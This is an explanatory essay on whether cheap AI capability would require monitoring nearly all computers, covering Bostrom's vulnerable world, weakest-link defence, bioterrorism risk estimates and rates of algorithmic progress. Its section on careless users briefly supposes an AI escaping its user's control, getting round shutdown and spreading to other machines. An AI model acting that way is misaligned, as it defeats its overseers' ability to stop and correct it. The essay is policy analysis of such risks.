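# Why Cheap Dangerous Capability Would Require Near-Total Coverage of Computing Devices

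## The argument from cheap capability to universal monitoring

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware that runs it. Companies train leading AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, and a government that knows where those chips are and what they are doing can enforce rules on the people who own them. This works only while dangerous work takes a lot of hardware. If an ordinary computer were enough, inspectors could watch every large data centre in the world and still miss the machine that mattered. From that possibility comes an argument for monitoring nearly all computers:

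1. The compute (computing power) that a given AI capability requires falls over time.
2. Some AI capability would let its user cause a catastrophe. The least compute that provides it, the danger threshold, will fall until one common machine, such as a gaming PC, is enough.
3. Any one of those machines then suffices, so a single user who wants a catastrophe can cause it.
4. Some users will want one, and nothing except monitoring will stop them.
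5. Therefore monitoring must reach almost every such machine.

The conclusion depends on the fourth premise. Governments would not need to monitor computing devices if nobody wanted to cause a catastrophe, or if vaccines and locked laboratories would prevent one anyway.

### Easy nukes

The argument's clearest ancestor is a thought experiment in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are very hard to produce, which is a large part of why only nine states have nuclear weapons and no private group is known to have ever had one. Bostrom supposes that Szilard had instead found a way to make a bomb with a piece of glass, a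 metal object and a battery.

In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard has to tell other physicists what he fears to persuade them to keep quiet, which spreads the secret. A government could ban nuclear physics, but some expelled students would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the discovery on their own. It could confiscate the ingredients, but glass and metal are everywhere and some people would hide their batteries. So the authorities end up watching people, using paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

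Bostrom generalises the story into the vulnerable world hypothesis, which says that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The default condition is roughly the present one. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group on their territory from doing something, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes it. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. And human motives vary widely enough that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly.

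Surveillance of everyone comes into it because the other remedies run out. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which in a population of eight billion means more than 8,000 people. The threat of punishment does not deter them. Halving their number would help surprisingly little: he guesses at a 5 or 10 per cent reduction in risk, since for some technologies one willing person would be enough. Control of materials, the method that has worked tolerably well for uranium, fails when the ingredients are already in every house. What remains is to catch people while they prepare, and since nobody knows in advance who they are, that means watching everyone. (He sketches such a scheme and puts a price on it.)

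Bostrom calls the hypothesis "an open question", but adds that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He does not recommend universal surveillance on balance. He grants that it could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose itself on everyone else, and he declines to weigh those dangers against the benefit.

In Bostrom's easy nukes story, a lone bomber can destroy a city, but devastating civilisation takes hundreds of bombers. He contrasts this with "moderately easy bio-doom", in which five semi-skilled people work for a year and release one agent that kills billions. Monitoring computers to stop nine attackers in ten would save most of the cities if each machine could do only city-sized harm, but it may only delay the end if a single machine could destroy civilisation. The case for near-total coverage of computers depends mostly on the second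 kind of harm, so anyone who makes it needs to explain how a computer would cause such harm.

### From watching people to watching processors

Bostrom also describes milder measures that work against particular dangers. For example, a society could restrict DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine, so it would not need to monitor the rest of the population. Compute governance applies the same idea to AI. Anyone who wants to build or run a model needs processors, which regulators can count more easily than they can judge people's intentions.

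Three terms recur in discussions of how many devices monitoring would have to cover. Compute is an amount of calculation, or the capacity to do it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and researchers measure a training run by its total FLOP. Grok 4, the largest known run as of mid-2026, took about 5×10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. An H100-equivalent is an amount of hardware with the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts came to about 1.7 million of them. Epoch AI converts other chips into this unit by their top speed at 8-bit arithmetic, and warns that their real usefulness depends on the task. This matters more for small machines, where a model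 may not fit in memory however fast the chip is.

Large-scale AI training is currently a good target for monitoring. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues give four reasons in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. Inspectors can detect it, because it takes thousands of chips and a lot of power. Governments can deny chips to particular users, which they can hardly do with an algorithm. Chips and their use can be measured. And very few companies can make the chips. BlueDot Impact's *How could governments help positively influence the trajectory of powerful AI?* names the main companies: Nvidia, which has around 70 per cent of chip sales; TSMC in Taiwan, which makes around 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips; and ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require.

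The sites are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the biggest, at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in operation, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. Outsiders can follow construction through satellite images and public permits. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* did so for 13 American sites that held about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute in late 2025. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of that year, but the remaining 29 per cent still amounted to something like four million H100-equivalents.

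All of this concerns training, the long calculation that produces a model. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computing power. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the type of processor that does most AI work) to train and then run on a cluster of only a few. The model is a file of numbers called weights. For the top open models, this file is about one terabyte, which fits on an external hard drive.

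A developer who publishes that file has released an open-weight model, which anyone with enough hardware can run without asking the developer. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss-20B, which runs on one gaming GPU. That same month, Epoch AI found that the best models that run on a single card costing under $2,500 matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The true lag may be somewhat longer, because small open models are more likely to have been tuned for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI also reports that the best open models of any size have trailed closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026.

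The bottleneck that makes monitoring practical applies mostly to training, and two things get around it. Publication or theft of a dangerous model's weights does so at once. Algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute a capability requires, does so gradually, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it as the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) argues that the size of cluster that needs monitoring shrinks every year. If nothing interrupts this, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous", and the necessary chips would be as common as glass rather than scarce like uranium.

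Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. They propose acting earlier, by banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and restricting research that makes AI cheaper. Barnett works with them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a halt to frontier AI development. He also expects compute governance to become infeasible if a single consumer GPU can ever train a catastrophically dangerous model. For all of them, the argument implies that controls must be in place before that happens.

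Heim and colleagues accept that efficiency gains weaken hardware controls, but still advise governments to exclude small-scale computing from them. Compute governance can lead to leaks of private data, infringements of civil liberties and abuse of concentrated power, and they argue that focusing on large-scale computing would limit these harms. They think the effect of efficiency gains matters more or less depending on whether the concern is relative or absolute capability. As long as more computing power yields better models, the most capable ones will probably keep coming from a few developers, whom governments can still regulate through their hardware. The argument for universal monitoring is about the absolute level of capability at which a catastrophe becomes possible, and a better model in someone else's data centre helps only if somebody uses it for defence.

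### Thresholds, coverage and leakage

The danger threshold is the least compute someone would need to cause a catastrophe, given the methods and models available at the time. Nobody knows where it lies. Suppose an unpublished model could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, and that training it took 10,000 H100s but running it takes eight. For an outsider who has to train a copy, the threshold is 10,000 chips. If the weights leak, it drops to eight, even without progress in algorithms. If someone later compresses the model to fit on a gaming graphics card, it drops to one ordinary computer.

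A monitoring limit is the cluster size above which the law requires monitoring, and legislators can set it anywhere. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, and would prohibit larger clusters outside monitored facilities. If the danger threshold were eight H100-equivalents, someone could legally own an eight-chip server capable of causing a catastrophe without being monitored.

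Coverage is the share of machines above the danger threshold that inspectors effectively monitor. If 2,000 clusters are above the threshold and inspectors effectively monitor 1,900, coverage is 95 per cent, whether the other 100 escaped monitoring through smuggling or because the law never applied to them.

Leakage is the number of machines that escape monitoring, in this case 100 clusters. If the threshold fell to a type of machine of which the world has 100 million, 95 per cent coverage would leave five million unmonitored, and coverage would have to reach 99.9999 per cent to bring leakage back down to 100. This is why the argument concludes that "almost every machine" must be covered. Scher and colleagues make the same point about today's chips when they insist on tracking down old stock as well as new, because the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as on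 their share of the total.

### What an assessor has to settle

Barnett concedes that nobody currently knows how much spread of hardware would be too much. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 open questions, including which compute would need monitoring after a halt in AI development. Someone who has to decide how much coverage a safeguard needs cannot wait for answers to all 400, but can work through a handful in order, because an early answer may make the later questions unnecessary.

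1. Could one person with one unmonitored machine cause a catastrophe, or would they still need materials, a laboratory, accomplices and some luck against the defences?
2. How small could the danger threshold become, and how soon?
3. How many machines above that threshold could go unmonitored before the risk became unacceptable?
4. Where would the monitoring limit have to lie, and how much of the hardware above it could inspectors actually find?
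5. If the threshold reached ordinary computers, what would it take to control those, and what would the controls cost their owners in money and liberty?
6. If no single measure can get leakage low enough, would several incomplete ones together reduce the risk by enough to be worth having?

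## Does a single unmonitored machine suffice?

Whether one gap in monitoring can undo the rest depends on how separate people's efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways in which individual contributions produce a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with a city under attack. If the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work, the city's protection is the sum of their efforts, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. If the enemy can climb over the wall at its lowest point, protection is the minimum effort, that of the laziest builder, which is the "weakest-link" case. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, protection is the maximum effort, or "best shot".

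In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks retells Hirshleifer's example of the weakest link, a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each islander builds the dyke along his own stretch of coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so a neighbour who built higher has wasted his labour.

Preventing a catastrophe can work the same way. If someone can start a pandemic from any country, 99 countries may gain little by watching their computers closely if the hundredth does not. Varian finds that adding people makes a system more reliable when it depends on the sum of their efforts, but less reliable when it depends on the smallest effort, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the effort very burdensome.

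The island analogy is more optimistic than the real situation in one respect, because every islander wants to stay dry. An islander who neglects his dyke floods himself, so nobody gains by leaving the work to others. In Varian's model, the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of protection for everyone. An attacker wants the flood and gets no benefit from safety, so that level falls to zero. Somebody else has to guard the attacker's stretch of coast, which is why the argument requires compulsory monitoring.

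Few real cases are as strict as the island. In a correction to his paper, Hirshleifer describes intermediate cases by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. Equal weights produce the sum, and putting all the weight on the smallest contribution produces the weakest link. With weights in between, the worst-guarded points count most, but the others still matter. Where monitoring falls on this scale depends largely on how freely attackers can choose a computer. Attackers who can use any computer will pick an unmonitored one, but those limited to what they have at home will often be using a monitored one.

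Brooks's more basic objection is that an anxious islander can build a dyke around his own land. On a square island split between two people, this takes three lengths of wall instead of two, but the neighbour's neglect no longer matters. Any country that can protect itself against an attack launched elsewhere also escapes the weakest-link problem, though with more effort than a shared defence would take. Chowdhury et al. (2016) add that detection can reverse the problem, because any one intelligence agency that uncovers a plot can stop it, while the plotters need every part of it to stay hidden. This makes large conspiracies easier to stop, but a plot by one person with a computer has few parts to detect.

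### Five conditions

The claim that one unmonitored machine suffices for a catastrophe holds only if all of these are true:

1. The machine provides the dangerous capability.
2. Its user needs no scarce material, rare skill or laboratory as well.
3. Somebody with access would use it that way, on purpose or through carelessness.
4. Defences fail to stop the harm once it has begun.
5. The harm is global and irreversible.

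The five conditions are not independent, so it would be a mistake to give each a rough probability and multiply them. A more capable AI makes the first condition more likely, but it may also teach the missing skills and help its user plan around the defences. Righetti (2025) faces this problem in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* when estimating the risk that a lone attacker starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. People who succeed in the laboratory are probably unusually able or persistent, so they are also more likely than average to get past suppliers' checks and the police.

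### The machine, and what else an attacker needs

Checking the first condition means testing what people can do with the best model that runs on the machine. Righetti proposes two tests for biology. One is a randomised trial, in which the AI counts as a concern if an extra 10 per cent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering can make an influenza virus with its help. In the other, a panel of experts judges whether the attack plans it helps to write are satisfactory. To assess the argument about ordinary computers, testers would have to use a model that fits on one, since results from a data-centre model are weak evidence about a gaming PC. They would also have to compare the model's help with what people can get elsewhere. If a commercial chatbot gives the same assistance to anyone who asks, monitoring home computers prevents very little. If the small machine's model does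 not reach the level of concern, only larger clusters are dangerous, and inspectors can leave the rest alone until the next test.

A machine that passes may still leave its user a long way from a weapon. Righetti's estimates for three groups compare the present with a future in which AI coaches people through both the laboratory work and the planning:

| Group | Number of people | Could make the virus in a laboratory: now / with AI | Would try in a given year, per million: now / with AI |
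|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% / 40% | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% / 11% | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% / 1% | 0.01 / 0.02 |

So even with a good AI coach, almost nine graduates in ten would fail. These figures are uncertain. Some experts Righetti interviewed thought a biology PhD would struggle with any virus outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could manage with online courses. Outside the laboratory, an attacker would also have to get the DNA, set up a sterile workspace, avoid the police and spread the virus. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had also tried to produce botulinum toxin but failed, plausibly because its equipment was not sterile. In a database of terrorist attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear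 weapons, individuals seeking biological agents obtained them in 10 of 48 cases.

When an attack needs something scarce, governments can control that instead of computers. According to *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023), the American weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that a crude nuclear bomb able to bring down a skyscraper would take plutonium, explosives and a few things from a hardware store. The design was so simple that Taylor refused to describe it. But states control the plutonium, so it has not mattered much that the rest is simple.

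The number of obstacles also affects who the likely attacker is. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of independent steps, where powerful actors are rare but more likely to succeed at each step. Suppose, as an invented example, that a powerful actor succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time and a weak one 50 per cent, and that weak actors are 100 times as common. If the attack takes ten steps, the powerful actor succeeds about 60 per cent of the time and the weak one about 0.1 per cent, so a successful attack is about six times as likely to come from a powerful actor. If it takes two steps, a successful attack is about 28 times as likely to come from a weak one. An AI that removes most of the steps would therefore move the danger from states towards individuals. But Sandberg and Nelson also find that when steps are unequal, the hardest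 one limits people most. If that step is laboratory work, an AI that removes the reading and planning would shift the danger less than the number of steps removed suggests.

All this applies to biology, where an attacker also needs a laboratory. A computer alone is enough only for harm done through other computers, such as an attack on power grids or an AI that escapes its user's control. Such harm requires no laboratory, so the argument for monitoring small machines depends on the other four conditions.

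### Who would do it?

A common objection to Bostrom is that very few people want a catastrophe. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, complained that researchers had hardly discussed which people would cause one if they had the means. *Who shapes global risk*, a review of later work, reports that Torres went on to propose a test, which asks whether a person would press a button that instantly killed all humans. Most terrorists would not press it; a rebel who wants to free his country, for example, has no use for a weapon that kills its inhabitants. Those who might press it include believers who hope to hasten an apocalypse, people who want to end all suffering by killing everything alive, radical environmentalists who think the Earth would be better off without humans, and lone killers such as one of the Columbine school shooters, who wrote in his diaries that he wanted to kill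 mankind.

The same review reports a 2023 search by Kallenborn and Ackerman that found no group with both the will to destroy humanity and the means. Even Aum Shinrikyo is a doubtful case. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members after the sarin attack and concluded that they expected others to cause the apocalypse, and hoped to survive it and hold power in Japan. That weakens Aum as evidence that people want extinction. It weakens Bostrom's use of the example less, because he says only that the cult would probably have used nuclear or biological weapons if it had obtained them, and a group could do that without wanting to kill everyone.

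A further objection is that people who want destruction for its own sake are likely to be isolated and not very competent, while those who want something else can be bargained with or appeased. The best reply is that cheap capability makes up for isolation and incompetence. If 100 million people owned a machine that was enough by itself, the lowest rate in Righetti's table, 0.01 attempts per million people per year, would mean one attempt a year. The rate might well be higher, because Righetti assumes that some people become more willing to try once success looks more likely. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* similarly attributes the rarity and weakness of past bioterrorism mostly to the limits of technology.

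The benefit of having fewer willing people depends on how many could act. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because he is uncertain how destructive a new technology would be. He treats it as roughly equally likely that one person could kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everybody. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could therefore also vary by about four factors of ten. Halving the residual makes a difference only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two is about 0.3 of a factor of ten, so the chance of this is about 0.3 out of 4, or 7.5 per cent.

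This reasoning assumes that everyone in the residual can act, but in Righetti's model hardly anyone can. The model puts the present chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker at 0.15 per cent per year. About one attack in five would cause an epidemic, so this implies one attack about every 130 years. With the AI coach, the chance rises to about 1 per cent, or one attack every 20 years. (Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1 per cent at present and 0.6 per cent with the coach.) When attacks are that rare, halving the number of willing people roughly halves the risk. The objection that few people want a catastrophe is therefore strong today, but it weakens as the means to cause one spread.

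### Malicious and careless users

Everything so far concerns deliberate misuse. A very capable AI could also cause a catastrophe its user never wanted, by pursuing an aim of its own when the user cannot stop it. This is called loss of control, and a user could cause it through carelessness alone.

Many more people are careless than malicious. If one in 10,000 of the same 100 million owners ran a dangerous system without adequate precautions, that would be 10,000 people. They would have ordinary reasons to run it. Bostrom suggests that a private gain of less than 1 per cent of income might tempt half of humanity into an action that would devastate civilisation if that many people took it. A highly capable AI would presumably be worth more than that to its owner. Expertise gives only partial protection against accidents. American scientists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield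 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion.

In biology, by contrast, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes only about 5 per cent of the catastrophic risk from human actors to accidents by well-intentioned scientists, on the grounds that making a doomsday pathogen takes malice and a good deal of fine-tuning. The only exception it identifies is mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules of ordinary life, which some scientists were aiming to create for legitimate reasons. It treats AIs that act as attackers as a separate category, whose risk might come to exceed that from all human actors. Such an AI would do the planning and fine-tuning itself, so its user would not have to.

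But an AI would have to be much more capable to escape a careless novice than to help a malicious one. It could help by giving good instructions, but to escape it would need to act on its own for long periods, get round attempts to shut it down and probably obtain money or more hardware. Misuse may therefore become possible with much less compute than loss of control, so an assessor should estimate the two thresholds separately. An escaped AI that needed more hardware would have to move onto other people's machines, where monitoring might catch it, so monitoring large clusters would be useful even if the AI escaped from a home computer.

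The law can do more about carelessness than about malice. In Varian's weakest-link model, everyone takes the right amount of care under a negligence rule, in which a court sets a standard and anyone who falls short of it pays for the resulting losses. Nobody could collect damages after the end of civilisation, so a rule for dangerous AI would have to penalise careless conduct before any harm occurred. Such a rule would still deter most people, who want neither the disaster nor the fine, but it would not deter everyone. Bostrom points out that one actor's caution achieves little if many incautious actors soon follow.

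### Defence and the size of the harm

An assessor can judge whether defences would fail by comparing how long it takes to notice an attack and respond with how long it takes for the harm to grow beyond containment. Exercises and past outbreaks give some idea of both. Righetti's figure is that one attack in five would take off, so most would die out even after the attacker had made the virus and got past the police. A dangerous technology also need not remain dangerous, because in Bostrom's account a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable. Defenders with better computers than the attacker may find that protection first. Where defence works well enough, stronger defence may be a better use of money than wider monitoring.

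The assessor then has to ask how bad the harm would be, whether it would spread by itself and whether the world could recover. Righetti's central estimate is that an epidemic started by a lone attacker would kill 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, which is about 1.2 billion people, or nearly 500 times as many. Preventing 2.5 million deaths would justify great effort and expense, but civilisation would survive if we failed. The harm would add up attack by attack, as with the bombs in the easy nukes story, so incomplete monitoring would still save many lives.

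Fraud is a clearer example of harm that adds up. Suppose criminals use AI on 100,000 computers to run scams, and each computer costs its victims $50,000 a year, for a total of $5 billion a year. Monitoring that shuts down 90 per cent of the computers saves $4.5 billion, unless the criminals move to the machines that remain. This is Hirshleifer's sum, in which each computer covered reduces the harm proportionally, so nobody would insist on covering the last one regardless of expense. Harm of this kind can still be enormous, as in Bostrom's example of a global warming several times worse than the real one, where many small emissions together devastate civilisation. But a government that cut those emissions by 90 per cent would still remove most of the problem, and a single driver who cheated would make no noticeable difference.

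### Is there a trend, and is there a recipe?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post about Bostrom's paper, he writes that people often warn of individuals doing ever more damage with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking, but that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Sandberg, who had compared weapons by an index of lethality. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

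Hanson is right that the burden of proof lies with anyone who proposes to monitor everybody. But a flat record is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sandberg's later model with Nelson also predicts one. When an attack takes many steps, removing a few leaves weak actors almost as harmless as before, and their share of the danger grows quickly only when few steps remain. The important measure is which steps AI has already removed, and trials like the one Righetti proposes would show this sooner than a count of deaths would.

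Nielsen raises a different doubt, which is that a "recipe for ruin" may not exist. He uses the term for something simple and easy to carry out that would do immense damage and that governments could hardly control. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without much stronger policing or global governance. He considers it an open question which hypothesis is right, with many positions in between, and does not think physics alone can settle it. For instance, whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends on the immunity people have already acquired.

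Nielsen also gives the best replies to anyone reassured by this. William Leahy, a senior American admiral who had taught physics and chemistry, said that the atomic bomb would never go off, and without modern physics his disbelief was reasonable. It is also little reassurance that no recipe for ruin has arisen in nature in billions of years, because natural processes explore a vast number of possibilities at random, whereas a scientist who understands the subject can go straight to the dangerous ones. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, each grain under a thin protective coat. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but once they knew enough chemistry, any of them could start one that burned across the planet.

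Searching for a recipe to settle the matter would be reckless, and Nielsen thinks scientists should resist doing so, though he admits the puzzle attracts him. Policymakers must therefore decide on monitoring without knowing the answer. Hanson also objects that extreme, unlikely scenarios are a poor basis for policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. Every story in which too little government ends in disaster can be matched by one in which too much does, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other. The objection is strongest against measures that only the extreme scenario could justify. Screening orders for dangerous DNA would be useful even if AI never gave anyone the means to end civilisation, because it also hinders attackers who use no AI. Inspecting every home computer has no obvious second use of comparable value.

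## Estimating the smallest computer that could be dangerous

Although nobody knows where the danger threshold lies, an assessor can estimate when it might fall to the size of a particular machine:

1. Choose a capability and a test for it, such as coaching a science graduate through making an influenza virus. "Human-level AI" is too vague, since two testers could disagree by years about when it had arrived.
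2. Find the training compute of the first model that passes the test.
3. Choose a rate at which the compute needed for that capability falls each year.
4. Compare the result with what one machine can do in the time its owner is willing to wait.

Suppose the first model took C FLOP, the machine can do M FLOP in the time allowed, and the compute required falls by a factor of r every year. The machine then becomes dangerous after log(C/M) ÷ log(r) years.

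Suppose the capability first takes 10^26 FLOP to train. A consumer graphics card that sustains 10^14 FLOP a second does about 3×10^21 FLOP in a year, so it would need some 32,000 years to repeat the original run. Barnett cites estimates that the training compute for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how long the gap would take to close at three rates in that range, for the card and for a server with eight H100s that does about 10^23 FLOP a year.

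| Yearly fall in compute needed | One consumer graphics card | Server with eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9.4 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 4.5 years | 3.0 years |
| 60 times | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |

The starting point of 10^26 FLOP, about a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4, is an assumption. Nobody knows whether that much training is enough for any catastrophic capability. The years are also counted from the day the first such model appears, whenever that is. But a wrong starting point changes the answer less than a wrong rate does. If the capability needed 10^27 FLOP, the card would become dangerous two years later at the slowest rate in the table and seven months later at the fastest.

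Better hardware would shorten these times. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.3 times a year, which brings the 9.4 years down to 7.6 for a card of the same price. Limited memory could lengthen them. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes cannot hold a large model while training it, so its owner would have to train a small one or lose much of the card's speed to moving data. The calculation also assumes that the owner lets the card run for a whole year, and that nobody pools several cards.

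### Where the 3 and the 60 come from

The low figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted text in standard collections. They started from a known scaling law, in which a model's prediction error L depends on its number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside it) and the amount of training text D:

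L = A/N^α + B/D^β

They then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each piece of text count for more by a constant percentage each year, and fitted those percentages to the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a model that needs fewer parameters or less text also needs less compute. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. It therefore fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

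The method assumes that all developers have equally good techniques at any one time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the study's lead author, now calls this assumption clearly false and accepts that it could make the estimate much too high or too low. The study also covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, which includes teaching models to reason through a problem before they answer.

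The 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher, who also led the writing of the proposal to ban large training runs, scored models from 2023 to 2025 on an index of ten AI benchmarks. For each of several score levels, Scher recorded the least training compute any model had needed so far to reach that level, and fitted a line to the decline over time. The median slope is a 16-fold fall per year, while a weighted average of the slopes gives about 60-fold, with weights Scher chose by judgement.

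The slopes range from 2 times a year at one score level to 30,000 at another. The level with the 30,000 slope begins with Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it a week later with far less compute. Scher points out that training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. Leaving out Grok 3 and another model that critics considered wasteful lowered the average to 44 but did not change the median. Scher's best guess is 20 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

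Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that such a wide spread of results shows the method is unreliable. Shah also thinks the method overstates progress, because developers are more likely to have tuned newer models for benchmarks, and because reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute each time they run. Even so, he and Scher made similar forecasts. Scher predicted that by September 2026, matching a model released a year earlier would take 20 times less compute, and Shah predicted about 13 times less.

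Most other estimates lie between 3 and 60 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale, and its main method gives about 6 times a year. As a check, the same study looked for models that had matched earlier ones with less compute, and found a median of about 10 times a year, with a range from 2 to 400. In a survey of the literature, Ho estimates 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, but warns that this is a guess that might change from day to day. With that interval, the card in the example becomes dangerous after 2.6 to 15 years.

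Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability that already exists, which they can do with the help of the existing model. In distillation, for example, they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities using 3 per cent of its training compute. These figures exclude the compute used to train the larger model.

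Leaving that out is right for the danger threshold, provided the attacker can access the larger model. Anyone can distil a model whose weights are public, and a customer may be able to distil one that a company sells access to. If the only dangerous model stays inside a company, outsiders cannot distil it, and one of the lower rates better indicates how soon they could train their own.

### Why falling prices are a poor substitute

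Prices are much easier to observe than training compute. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 13 each year. The estimate is based on the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, the cheapest way to get 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

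Using this 13 in the third step of the procedure would be a mistake, because it is the price of running a model, whereas the third step concerns the compute for training one. The two can move in opposite directions. A developer who trains a small model on far more text than usual uses extra compute for training and gets a model that is cheaper to run. This does not reduce the compute somebody would need to train an equally good model at home.

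Prices also depend on profit margins and the cost of chips. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance at first falls by a factor of 75 a year, but two years later by a factor of only 4.7. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It then looked at open models alone, to exclude the effects of competition, and divided out the falling price of hardware, which left a factor of only about 3 a year for better algorithms.

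That 3 matches the pre-training figure, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists both alongside a guess of 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The agreement is weak confirmation because one number describes training, another describes running costs, and the third is an informal guess.

The choice of method can change a price estimate as much as the technology does. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the advertised prices of models fell by about 10 per cent a year, while prices adjusted for quality roughly halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models produce much more text per task. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the quality-adjusted index shifted by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a total fall of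 0.73. Estimates of training compute that rely on benchmark scores could be just as sensitive to the choice of benchmarks.

The slowdown in the price data does belong in the calculation. If the compute needed for a capability also fell at an initial rate of 75 times a year, slowed to 4.7 times a year over the first two years and then stayed at that rate, the card in the example would catch up after about five years. At a constant 75 times a year, it would catch up in less than two and a half. An assessor who measures the rate just after a capability appears may therefore estimate a date that is much too early.

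### Do small computers get the same gains?

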